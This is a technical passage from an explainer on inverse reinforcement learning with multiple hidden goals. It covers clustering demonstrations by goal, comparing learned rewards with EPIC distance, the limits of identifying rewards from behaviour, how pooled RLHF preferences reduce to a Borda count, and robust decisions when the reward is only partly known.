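The first step turns each demonstration into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. A transformer, a neural network that can relate distant parts of a sequence, reads the states and actions and produces a summary vector. During training it reads each demonstration twice with different parts of the network randomly switched off, which gives two slightly different vectors, $z_i$ and $z_i'$. The main part of the loss is

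$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i,z_i')/\rho\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\rho\big)}$$

where sim measures how closely two vectors point the same way, $\rho$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences, and the sum covers all the other vectors in the batch. The loss falls when the two versions of one demonstration are close together and far from everything else. Further terms pull each demonstration towards short segments of itself, and those segments towards one another. Removing the segment terms lowered the adjusted Rand index from 0.62 to 0.27 in the reaching task.

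This training never uses a goal, and it pushes apart two demonstrations of the same goal if they are in the same batch. Demonstrations of the same goal end up close together only because the network tends to map similar movements to similar vectors.

The second step links each demonstration to its nearest neighbours in the embedding. If the resulting graph has disconnected parts, each part becomes a group. Otherwise, the method runs the Leiden algorithm, which searches for groups with more internal links than expected by chance. A resolution setting determines how fine the groups are. The method tries many resolutions and numbers of neighbours, and keeps the grouping that changes least when these settings change slightly. It treats groups with fewer than 2% of the demonstrations as noise, so it can miss a rare goal.

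Finally, each group gets its own reward from an ordinary single-goal method, either adversarial IRL or GAIL.

Mone and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots with 100 demonstrations of each goal. Reacher is a two-jointed arm with six targets, and Pusher is an arm that pushes an object to one of six places. The other three robots each move forwards, move backwards or stay still. The main comparison was with Ess-InfoGAIL, an adversarial method that learns contexts and policies together but needs a fixed $K$ and labels for a few demonstrations. The scores are adjusted Rand indices, and the k-means column shows clustering of the raw recordings with the true $K$.

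| Task (true goals) | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | K = 6 | K = 12 | k-means, true K | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (6) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Pusher (6) | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Walker (3) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Hopper (3) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah (3) | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL sorted best when $K$ was right. Its drop at other values may be partly due to the labels, because the researchers removed the labels for three goals to make $K$ too small and duplicated labels to make it too large. In Pusher and Hopper, k-means did as well as the new method, so the embedding helps mainly where the raw recordings overlap.

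A Dirichlet process method scored close to zero in all five tasks. The researchers had to remove its planning step because one round of the full version would have taken about 50 hours. The result shows how hard it is to use such methods with continuous movement, but it isn't a fair test of how well they sort demonstrations.

When new behaviour arrived later, the contrastive method kept its old groups and needed only brief retraining. It found the right additional groups in Reacher and Pusher, but split the new behaviour into too many groups in the other three tasks.

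### Twelve groups for six goals

In Reacher, the method found twelve groups, although the researchers had defined only six goals. A two-jointed arm can usually reach a point with its elbow bent either way, and the method had split each goal into two groups, one for each direction. For one target, the average elbow angle was −0.92 radians in one group and 1.96 in the other.

The adjusted Rand index of 0.63 understates how well the method sorted the demonstrations. Splitting six groups of 100 exactly in half, without mixing demonstrations from different groups, would give an index of 0.62. The method seems to have made almost no mistakes about which target an arm was reaching for.

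The split describes a real difference in behaviour. Policies trained on the twelve groups kept the elbow on the intended side, so a user could choose a direction, perhaps to avoid an obstacle. Ess-InfoGAIL did not allow this choice, and for one target its elbow angle varied widely between training runs.

Twelve is too high a count of goals, because a single policy, trained on a single reward, produced both groups for each target, and that reward depended on the fingertip and not the elbow. With real demonstrators, the analyst wouldn't know this, but could check by fitting a single reward to both groups and seeing whether it predicts new demonstrations as well as two separate rewards do. If it does, the groups probably differ in method and not in purpose. Merging them then doubles the data for that goal and shows the learner which part of the behaviour doesn't matter, as with the two people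 who walked round the puddles in different directions.

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Linear Public Good Games*, also sorted behaviour first but allowed goals to change within a group. They studied 2,938 people who repeatedly chose how much money to contribute to a shared pot. Their clustering stretches or compresses time, so two people who stop contributing in different rounds can still match. They then fitted hierarchical inverse Q-learning to each group, with one cooperative and one selfish intention. About 21% of people frequently switched between the two. Earlier studies had often put such people in a leftover category, such as "confused".

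### The distance between two rewards

EVD compares the policies that two rewards recommend in one environment, so it can miss differences that would matter elsewhere. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. A user prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks C above B. An agent with this reward behaves perfectly until A becomes unavailable, and then it picks C, the worst option.

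Their Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance compares the rewards directly. It has to ignore differences that never affect the best policy, such as doubling a reward or applying potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for any function $\Phi$ of the state. If $\gamma=0.9$ and $\Phi$ is 10 in cell 4 and zero elsewhere, a person gains 9 on entering the cell and loses 10 on leaving it. If they leave one step later, the loss is discounted to 9 at the time of entry, which cancels the gain.

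EPIC first removes the shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. EPIC then computes the correlation $\operatorname{corr}$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\operatorname{corr}}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards are 0 apart, uncorrelated rewards 0.71, and opposite rewards 1.

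The measured distance between two rewards depends on which transitions the analyst includes. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one except at a remote "mirage" state, where it was higher than at the real goal. The distance between the two rewards was 0.02 on transitions from random movement, which rarely reached the mirage state, and 0.40 on a mixture of random and expert movement. An agent trained on the altered reward scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

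They also prove that EPIC distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by following the wrong reward. The limit is $16c\lVert R\rVert D/(1-\gamma)$, where $D$ is the EPIC distance, $\lVert R\rVert$ is the size of the true reward, and $c$ accounts for transitions that the agents make more often than they appear in the chosen set. Under the same conditions, the true reward of any two policies can differ by at most $2c\lVert R\rVert/(1-\gamma)$, so the theorem adds information only when $D$ is below 1/8.

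### Good sorting with poor rewards

Mone and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between the learned rewards and the true rewards. In three tasks, their method sorted every demonstration correctly, so any remaining error came from learning the rewards.

| Task with perfect sorting | Adversarial IRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Hopper | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.44 | 0.37 |

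A distance of 0.34 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, and a distance of 0.72 to almost no correlation. All six distances are far above 1/8, so the theorem guarantees nothing about agents trained on these rewards.

Less accurate sorting often didn't make the learned rewards worse. In HalfCheetah, k-means with twelve clusters scored only 0.51 for sorting, but its adversarial IRL rewards were 0.44 from the truth, the same as with perfect sorting. In Hopper, k-means with three clusters also sorted perfectly, but its rewards averaged 0.63 from the truth instead of 0.56. The groups and the learning method were the same, so the gap gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance.

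The Reacher results show that unnecessary splitting can make the learned rewards less accurate. The twelve separate adversarial IRL rewards had an average distance of 0.71 from the true rewards, worse than the 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six contexts. Combining the two rewards for each target by taking the higher value at each point reduced the distance to 0.54.

Katupilla and Lakshminath's run with perfect sorting had the same problem. They scaled the learned and true weights to length 1 before comparing them, so identical rewards would be 0 apart and rewards at right angles would be 1.41 apart. The average distance in this run was 1.36, compared with 1.19 for a single reward fitted to everyone. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the sampler accurately recovered the weights that mattered.

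EPIC distances may exaggerate some of these errors. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that removing the shaping involves evaluating a learned reward on transitions unlike its training data, where its values can be inaccurate. Some of those transitions may be physically impossible. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type is "sound", because a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the best and worst an agent could do. EPIC also needs the true reward to measure a learned reward's error, so for real demonstrators it can only compare one learned reward with another.

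### Testing the result

An analyst with real data therefore needs several tests, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least work. It is worth setting aside all demonstrations from some of the people before fitting anything, and leaving them untouched until $K$ is fixed.

A useful first check is to repeat the fit from several starting points. The pairing step in LiMIIRL's metric can match the contexts across runs, and then the adjusted Rand index can be used to compare the groups and EPIC to compare the rewards. It is also useful to refit on part of the data. Hausladen and colleagues repeated their clustering 100 times on random samples of 80% of the participants and recorded how often each person returned to the same group. Someone who keeps moving between groups shouldn't get a firm label. Repeated fits can't reveal an error that all the runs share, such as missing the same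 errand because the features don't record what people are carrying.

The next step is to score the model's predictions for the people who were set aside, using only earlier steps to infer the context at each moment. The comparison should include a model with a single reward, models with one more and one fewer context, and a policy that copies actions without any reward. If the copying policy predicts just as well, the score is no evidence for the rewards. Even if the learned rewards predict clearly better, the score can't distinguish two rewards that predict the same behaviour in the recorded situations, like the corridor rewards that differed only for people who started near one end.

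The next step is to inspect the groups and segments, especially the demonstrations that fit each context best and those that the model can't place. Segments that end before anything has happened suggest noise, and groups that reach the same result in different ways may need merging. The analyst can also compare the contexts with a fact not used in the fitting, such as the storks' ages. People can explain almost any grouping after seeing it, so the analyst can mix in segments from a model fitted to scrambled data and ask a colleague who doesn't know which is which to pick out the real ones.

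A harder test is to change the environment and predict what people will do. The analyst should keep the rewards fixed, find a change for which the rival models predict different behavior, and write down the predictions before collecting new data. For the arm, the change could be an obstacle that prevents the elbow from bending one way. If the demonstrator bent it that way only for convenience, they will bend it the other way and reach for the same target.

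If new demonstrations are impossible, the analyst can at least train a new agent on each frozen reward in simulation. Gleave and colleagues did this with two adversarial IRL rewards in a maze. The policies trained alongside the rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7 in the same maze. The training algorithm can also cause such a failure, so it is worth checking that the algorithm succeeds with a reward known to be good. A success tests the reward only in the situations the agent encountered, so the mirage reward would pass in any maze where the agent cannot reach the mirage.

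Finally, the analyst should question the demonstrators, if they can answer. Asking them to choose between two outcomes that the candidate rewards rank differently is more informative than asking about their goals in general, and the analyst shouldn't reveal the context names until afterwards. Questions can also help show whether someone wanted a subgoal for itself or only as a means. But people may not know why they acted as they did, or may give a tidier account than the truth. If an answer contradicts the behaviour, the analyst can look for another change to the environment under which the two explanations predict different choices.

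## What demonstrations cannot settle

Some errors in a learned reward come from having too few demonstrations. If someone steps right from cell 4 on 90% of visits, an estimate of that rate from 100 recorded visits is typically off by 3 percentage points, and one from 10,000 visits by 0.3. Longer demonstrations make it easier to sort people by goal. Recordings from new places fill gaps, sometimes for people other than the one recorded, as in the low-rank model.

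More recordings can reduce some errors, but others would remain even if we recorded the demonstrators forever. To tell the two apart, suppose we already knew the exact probability of every action in every recorded situation. If we still couldn't answer a question, more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help us answer it.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

The best-understood case is potential shaping, which EPIC removes before it compares two rewards. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step, where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. As the earlier example of a potential in cell 4 showed, what the agent gains on entering a state cancels what it loses on leaving. Over a whole trajectory, the additions therefore come to

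$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change where it starts. Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If the task ends, the potential must be zero where it ends. A Boltzmann policy doesn't change either, because the $Q$ values of all the actions in a state shift by the same amount.

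Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, list every reward that fits a given policy in a known environment. For an agent of the maximum causal entropy type, with known $\beta$ and $\gamma$, they are

$$r(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. The corridor has seven cells and two actions, so there are 14 rewards to find. The policy supplies only seven numbers, the chance of stepping right in each cell, and the other seven are free. The rule that Tran and colleagues use, that rewards in each state average zero, picks one member of this family by convention.

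*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the ambiguity as holding "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general state and action spaces, where demonstrations also leave the reward undetermined wherever the demonstrator never goes.

This matters only when the environment changes. In the cell 4 example, the shaped reward $r(s,a)$ adds 9 for stepping right from cell 3 and subtracts 10 for any action in cell 4. If someone builds a wall between the two cells, the agent still gets 9 for trying to step right from cell 3, but it never reaches cell 4 and never loses the 10, so it will push against the wall forever.

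Economists face this problem when they predict the effect of a new law. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had varied so little that researchers couldn't tell directly from past behaviour what a cut would do. They had to estimate what car buyers wanted and calculate from that how buyers would respond.

### What several environments add

The ambiguity arises because a choice reflects both an action's immediate reward and what the action leads to. Suppose someone with $\gamma=0.9$ values one action 1.8 more than another. The action may give 1.8 more reward at once, or 2 more one step later. Someone else with the same reward function but $\gamma=0.5$ would value it 1.8 more in the first case and 1.0 more in the second. With $\beta=1$, this second person would choose it 86% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, so we can tell which reward is right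 by watching both people.

Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators with the same reward are enough to determine it, up to an added constant, if their discount rates or environments differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two demonstrators are not enough if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same false reward.

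Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that an analyst can run. For each action, put the matrices $I-\gamma_1T^1_a$ and $I-\gamma_2T^2_a$ side by side, then stack the results for all the actions. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1$$

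There are $2|S|$ unknowns, one value per state for each demonstrator, and the missing 1 is the constant.

Two people with different discount rates pass this test in the seven-cell corridor, provided that anyone who walks into an end wall stays in place. They fail it in a ring of eight cells because every step moves between an even cell and an odd one, so a bonus for being in even cells never affects anyone's choice.

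On a grid of 100 cells, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward from two experts in environments where moves went in the wrong direction at different rates. If the environments are nearly alike, the equations for recovering the reward are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward, though more data helps.

The difficult assumption in pooling two people's demonstrations is that both have the same reward. Unless we know this, we can explain any difference between their demonstrations as a difference in goals. Each context therefore needs its own demonstrations in varied environments, and we have to know which demonstrations belong together.

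Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts can determine the reward if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does. For example, a bonus of 100 on sunny days changes nobody's behaviour, because nobody can control the weather.

In hierarchical inverse Q-learning, a hidden context such as "thirsty" or "tired" sets the current goal, and contexts switch according to a Markov chain that the demonstrator can't influence. Adding 100 to every reward in the "thirsty" context would therefore leave a mouse's behaviour unchanged, so demonstrations can't show whether the mouse is better off thirsty or tired. An assistant that can change which goal a person has would need this kind of comparison, although one that only helps with the current goal would not.

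Finding the best policy for a new environment doesn't always require fully identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test, which checks whether every reward that fits the observed environments also leads to the best policy in a new one. This is true exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a windy grid with 400 states, they could never identify the reward, but experts in four different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced.

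### A change of goal or a memory

Layered rewards add further ambiguities. Someone walks to cell 1, at the left end of the corridor, then turns round and walks to the right end. A change of goal in cell 1 would produce this walk, but so would a single reward that depends on whether they have visited cell 1.

This equivalence holds for any model with hidden switches. Such a model gives a probability for each next action after each history. If we treat the history as the state, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a single reward that produces exactly those probabilities. In the earlier example, the person probably wanted the right end and then stepped left, and the switching model gives a 39.5% chance that their next step is to the right. With $\beta=1$ and $v=0$, a fixed reward of −0.93 for stepping right after that history and −0.50 for stepping left gives the same 39.5%.

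A reward defined over histories needs a separate entry for each history, so most people would prefer the switching model for its shorter description. The demonstrations themselves don't support either account over the other. In the key-and-door task, simplicity can't decide between them either, because remembering one bit takes no longer to describe than making one switch. Inferring a reward machine has a similar limit, since many machines can produce the same behaviour.

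The two accounts can differ about planning. A person with one long plan fetches the key to open the door, so they should stop if they see us brick up the door. A person who wants the key for now, and will want something else later, should still fetch it.

### A means or an end

Suppose there is no discounting, fetching a key carries a penalty of 2, and the key opens a door with a reward of 10. The key has no reward of its own. A learner infers the door's reward correctly but also assigns the key a reward of 3.

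| Situation | Choice | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked | Fetch the key, then go through | 8 | 11 |
| Door locked | Stay put | 0 | 0 |
| Door open | Go straight through | 10 | 10 |
| Door open | Fetch the key first | 8 | 11 |

An agent with the learned reward behaves perfectly while the door is locked, but when the door is open, it still goes for the key and loses 2.

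The demonstrators' occasional slips don't expose the error. How often they fail to set off depends on the total value of the trip, so we can infer only the combined value of the key and the door. A learner that assigns 3 to the key and 7 to the door predicts every slip correctly while the door is locked. When the door is open, it still assigns 8 to fetching the key first and 7 to going straight through. A properly shaped reward would avoid this mistake by subtracting the 3 when the agent went through the door with the key.

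Methods that learn subtasks are especially prone to keeping subgoals that are no longer useful. HIRL's progress bits can keep rewarding the agent for such a subgoal, and sequential windowed IRL still makes the agent reach it before moving on.

More recordings with the door locked would not help determine how much the key itself is worth to a person, but a single recording with the door open might. If a careful person goes straight through, the key can't be worth more than 2 to them. Rolland and colleagues' second test implies that demonstrations recorded under the changes that make the learned reward fail would also correct it.

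### A new goal, a new belief or a mistake

A person who still fetches the key after we brick up the door may want the key for its own sake, may not have noticed the bricks, or may be acting from habit. A change in behaviour is just as ambiguous. Someone who turns round in cell 6 may have a new goal, may have heard that the right-hand door is locked, or may have forgotten where they were going.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. We can observe only the policy $\pi$, and any pair with $p(R)=\pi$ explains it. Some of these pairs are absurd:

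| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in $\pi$, 0 for the rest |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in $\pi$, 0 for the rest |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude these pairs. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. We can turn a program for any pair that fits into a program for $\pi$ by adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than $\pi$. Each pair in the table needs only $\pi$ and a few extra lines, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

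A sensible pair is probably longer, because it must also specify which of the person's choices are errors and how large the errors are. For example, an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is not a proof. It is easier to show that simplicity can't separate the true pair from its reverse, which describes a person with the opposite reward who is systematically bad at pursuing it, because reversing both parts adds only two minus signs.

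Varied environments don't help here, because $\pi$ already covers what the person would do in every situation. The possible harm is also large. Whatever a helper does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits $\pi$.

Counting running time as well as program length would not help, because the planner in the table's first row only has to run $\pi$ and is therefore as fast as the behaviour it explains. Requiring planners and rewards of similar complexity excludes the three pairs above, but not a mixture that uses the first pair in half of all situations and the second in the rest. We could choose a programming language in which the sensible pair is short, but we would then be assuming the answer when we chose the language.

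A better reply is that people judge every day what others want and which of their actions are mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about likely goals and sensible behaviour that they couldn't have learned from observation alone.

That seems right, so the argument shows only that we need some assumption about planners, which could be a simple one. If we assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can already reject the reversed pair. The Boltzmann model assumes much more, namely that errors are random and that errors that lose more reward are rarer. Under that model only the shaping ambiguity remains, but we would misread anyone who makes the same mistake repeatedly, for example by inferring that a driver who takes the same wrong turn every day likes taking it.

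The same action can also fit different combinations of goals and beliefs. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds strong cards at poker, Bob bets very confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would help distinguish these explanations, but only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

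### Pooled preferences

We could ask people to compare outcomes instead of watching them act. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, fits a reward to people's choices between pairs of answers and then optimises it. The usual model of these choices is Bradley–Terry, which is a Boltzmann policy with two options. Option $a$ beats option $b$ with probability $\sigma(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b))$, where $\hat u$ is an option's score and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$.

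Developers usually pool the choices of many people, which brings the missing contexts back. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted scores then rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score. Without a penalty on large scores, the best fit satisfies

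$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)\quad\text{for every option }a$$

where $p(a,c)$ is how often people choose $a$ over $c$. The model has to match each option's average win rate, much as the pooled reward in the corridor had to match an average position.

Their proof includes an example with three options, which we can describe as ten people who always choose what they value more:

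| Option | Value to six people | Value to three people | Value to one person | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

Option A has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But B gets the highest score, because it beats C nine times out of ten. If nobody had asked about C, A would have scored highest.

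Solving the equations gives B a score 0.15 higher than A's. The fitted model therefore predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. With enough data, an analyst can see this mismatch and conclude that a single score doesn't fit.

Collecting more comparisons still won't reveal a population's average values. Suppose everyone values one option at 0, while half the population values the other at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. If the two halves instead valued it at 1 and −3, the average would be −1, but choices would still split evenly and the data would be identical. Pooling people's choices still ranks options correctly by average value if personal variation is independent and follows the same distribution for every option, with no gaps in that distribution. These conditions are unlikely to hold when people belong to groups with different goals.

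Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some comparisons concerned helpfulness and others harmlessness. To hide which was which, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. They then compared safe and harmful responses to 187 jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

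| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores, low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the same model. Learning a distribution didn't help until the researchers judged each answer by the low end of that distribution, which penalises answers that people disagree about. This is a sensible precaution when one of the hidden criteria is safety, but in other cases it could penalise an answer that a minority badly needs.

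Later work has both qualified and extended the Borda result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real systems see only a few comparisons and have to generalise across prompts, which obscures the voting rule they implement. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, let each user choose noisily and put everyone's values between 0 and 1. They ask how far the average value can fall below the best achievable. If each user makes one comparison, then for any method there is a population in which the best average is at least

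$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

times as high as the method's. With $\beta=5$, this is about 2.5. The guarantee for standard RLHF is worse. Its loss can be about twice as large when $\beta$ is high, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the trained model has to stay close to the original one. These are worst cases and don't measure what happens in a typical population.

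### Which remedy removes which ambiguity

| Remedy | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the same goal in varied environments | Shaping, means or ends, what triggers a change of goal | Reward or irrationality, which context is better for the person |
| Questioning the demonstrator | Means or ends, goal or belief, lasting disagreement or noise | Anything people don't know or misreport |
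| Assuming a known structure | Shaping, and reversed rewards if the structure includes a planner | Errors in the assumption |
| Acting on every reward that fits | Nothing, but it limits the loss | All of the ambiguities |

The form of the questions can hide why people's answers differ. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers an even split between two options when people answer anonymously and have to choose. Everyone may be choosing at random, in which case the noise should be averaged out. If half firmly prefer each option, people should be served differently, and if everyone thinks the question has no answer, something else should be asked.

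We can tell these cases apart by asking each person twice and allowing people to abstain. People with firm preferences give the same answer both times, while people who answer at random often don't. The rate at which different people disagree, minus the rate at which people disagree with themselves, is exactly half of the paper's measure of lasting disagreement. Abstentions show how many people have no preference. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues needed both changes to choose the right response reliably, and anonymous forced choices did little better than guessing. They built the simulations to match their theory, which assumes that repeated answers are independent once we know who is answering. A person who remembers their first answer and repeats it would look more certain than they are.

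Correct assumptions about a reward's structure can make it much easier to identify. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes by itself, so no number of demonstrations could identify an unrestricted reward. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), two experts were enough to recover the weights exactly. Assuming that the reward depends only on the current state can also remove the shaping ambiguity, and one demonstrator is then enough in the seven-cell corridor. But a reward of 3 for a key also depends only on the state, so anyone who assumes this should check that it doesn't lead them to treat a means as an end.

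### Acting on every reward that fits

If demonstrations leave some ambiguity about the reward, we can keep every reward that fits them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. For each demonstrator, the analyst states how far their behaviour might fall short of the best possible. The method then keeps only the rewards under which no demonstrator does worse than their stated limit.

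Suppose going through an open door earns a reward of 10, fetching a key first subtracts 2, and we want to know how much reward the key itself adds. Ann goes straight through, and we know her total is within 1 of the best possible, so the key is worth at most 3. Ben fetches the key first, and we know his total is within 2 of the best possible, so the key is worth at least 0. Together, their demonstrations narrow the key's value to between 0 and 3, even though neither has to be an expert.

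Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards, and shrinks it if the new demonstrator is good enough and spends enough time doing things nobody else has done. With the right coverage, a group's demonstrations can determine which rewards fit the optimal policy even if nobody in the group is close to optimal. They also construct cases where maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error while the error bound for their own method shrinks towards zero. All of these results depend on the limits we state for how far each demonstrator falls below the best. If Ben is 2 below the best and we say he is within 1.5, we exclude the true reward, and the method gives no warning unless the set becomes empty.

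Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, address what to do with such a set $\mathcal R$. They choose the action or policy $x$ whose worst loss is smallest:

$$x^*=\arg\min_x\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\text{loss}(r,x)$$

If the key is worth between 0 and 3, going straight through an open door loses at most 1, and fetching the key first loses at most 2. A robot that must choose should go straight through, which avoids the error of the learner that gave the key a reward of 3. The remaining worst-case loss of 1 measures how inadequate the data are for this decision. When the door is locked, the worst-case loss is zero because fetching the key is best under every reward in the set.

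The answer depends on the most extreme rewards in the set. If we knew only that Ann was within 4 of the best, the key could be worth up to 6. Going straight through might then lose 4, so the cautious choice would be to fetch the key. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is the limiting case, where we assume nothing about planners, so every reward stays in the set and being cautious no longer helps us choose. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm also covers only one kind of decision so far, estimating how much better one policy is than another, and their experiment is a proof of concept.

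Neither method sorts demonstrations by goal. If we treat each of the ten people in the corridor as a perfect planner and keep only the rewards that fit all of them, every remaining reward makes both ends equally good from cell 4, a compromise that none of the ten wanted. We have to sort the demonstrations first and keep a separate set of rewards for each context. If the sorting is uncertain, each plausible sorting gives different sets, and a cautious robot has to consider them all.
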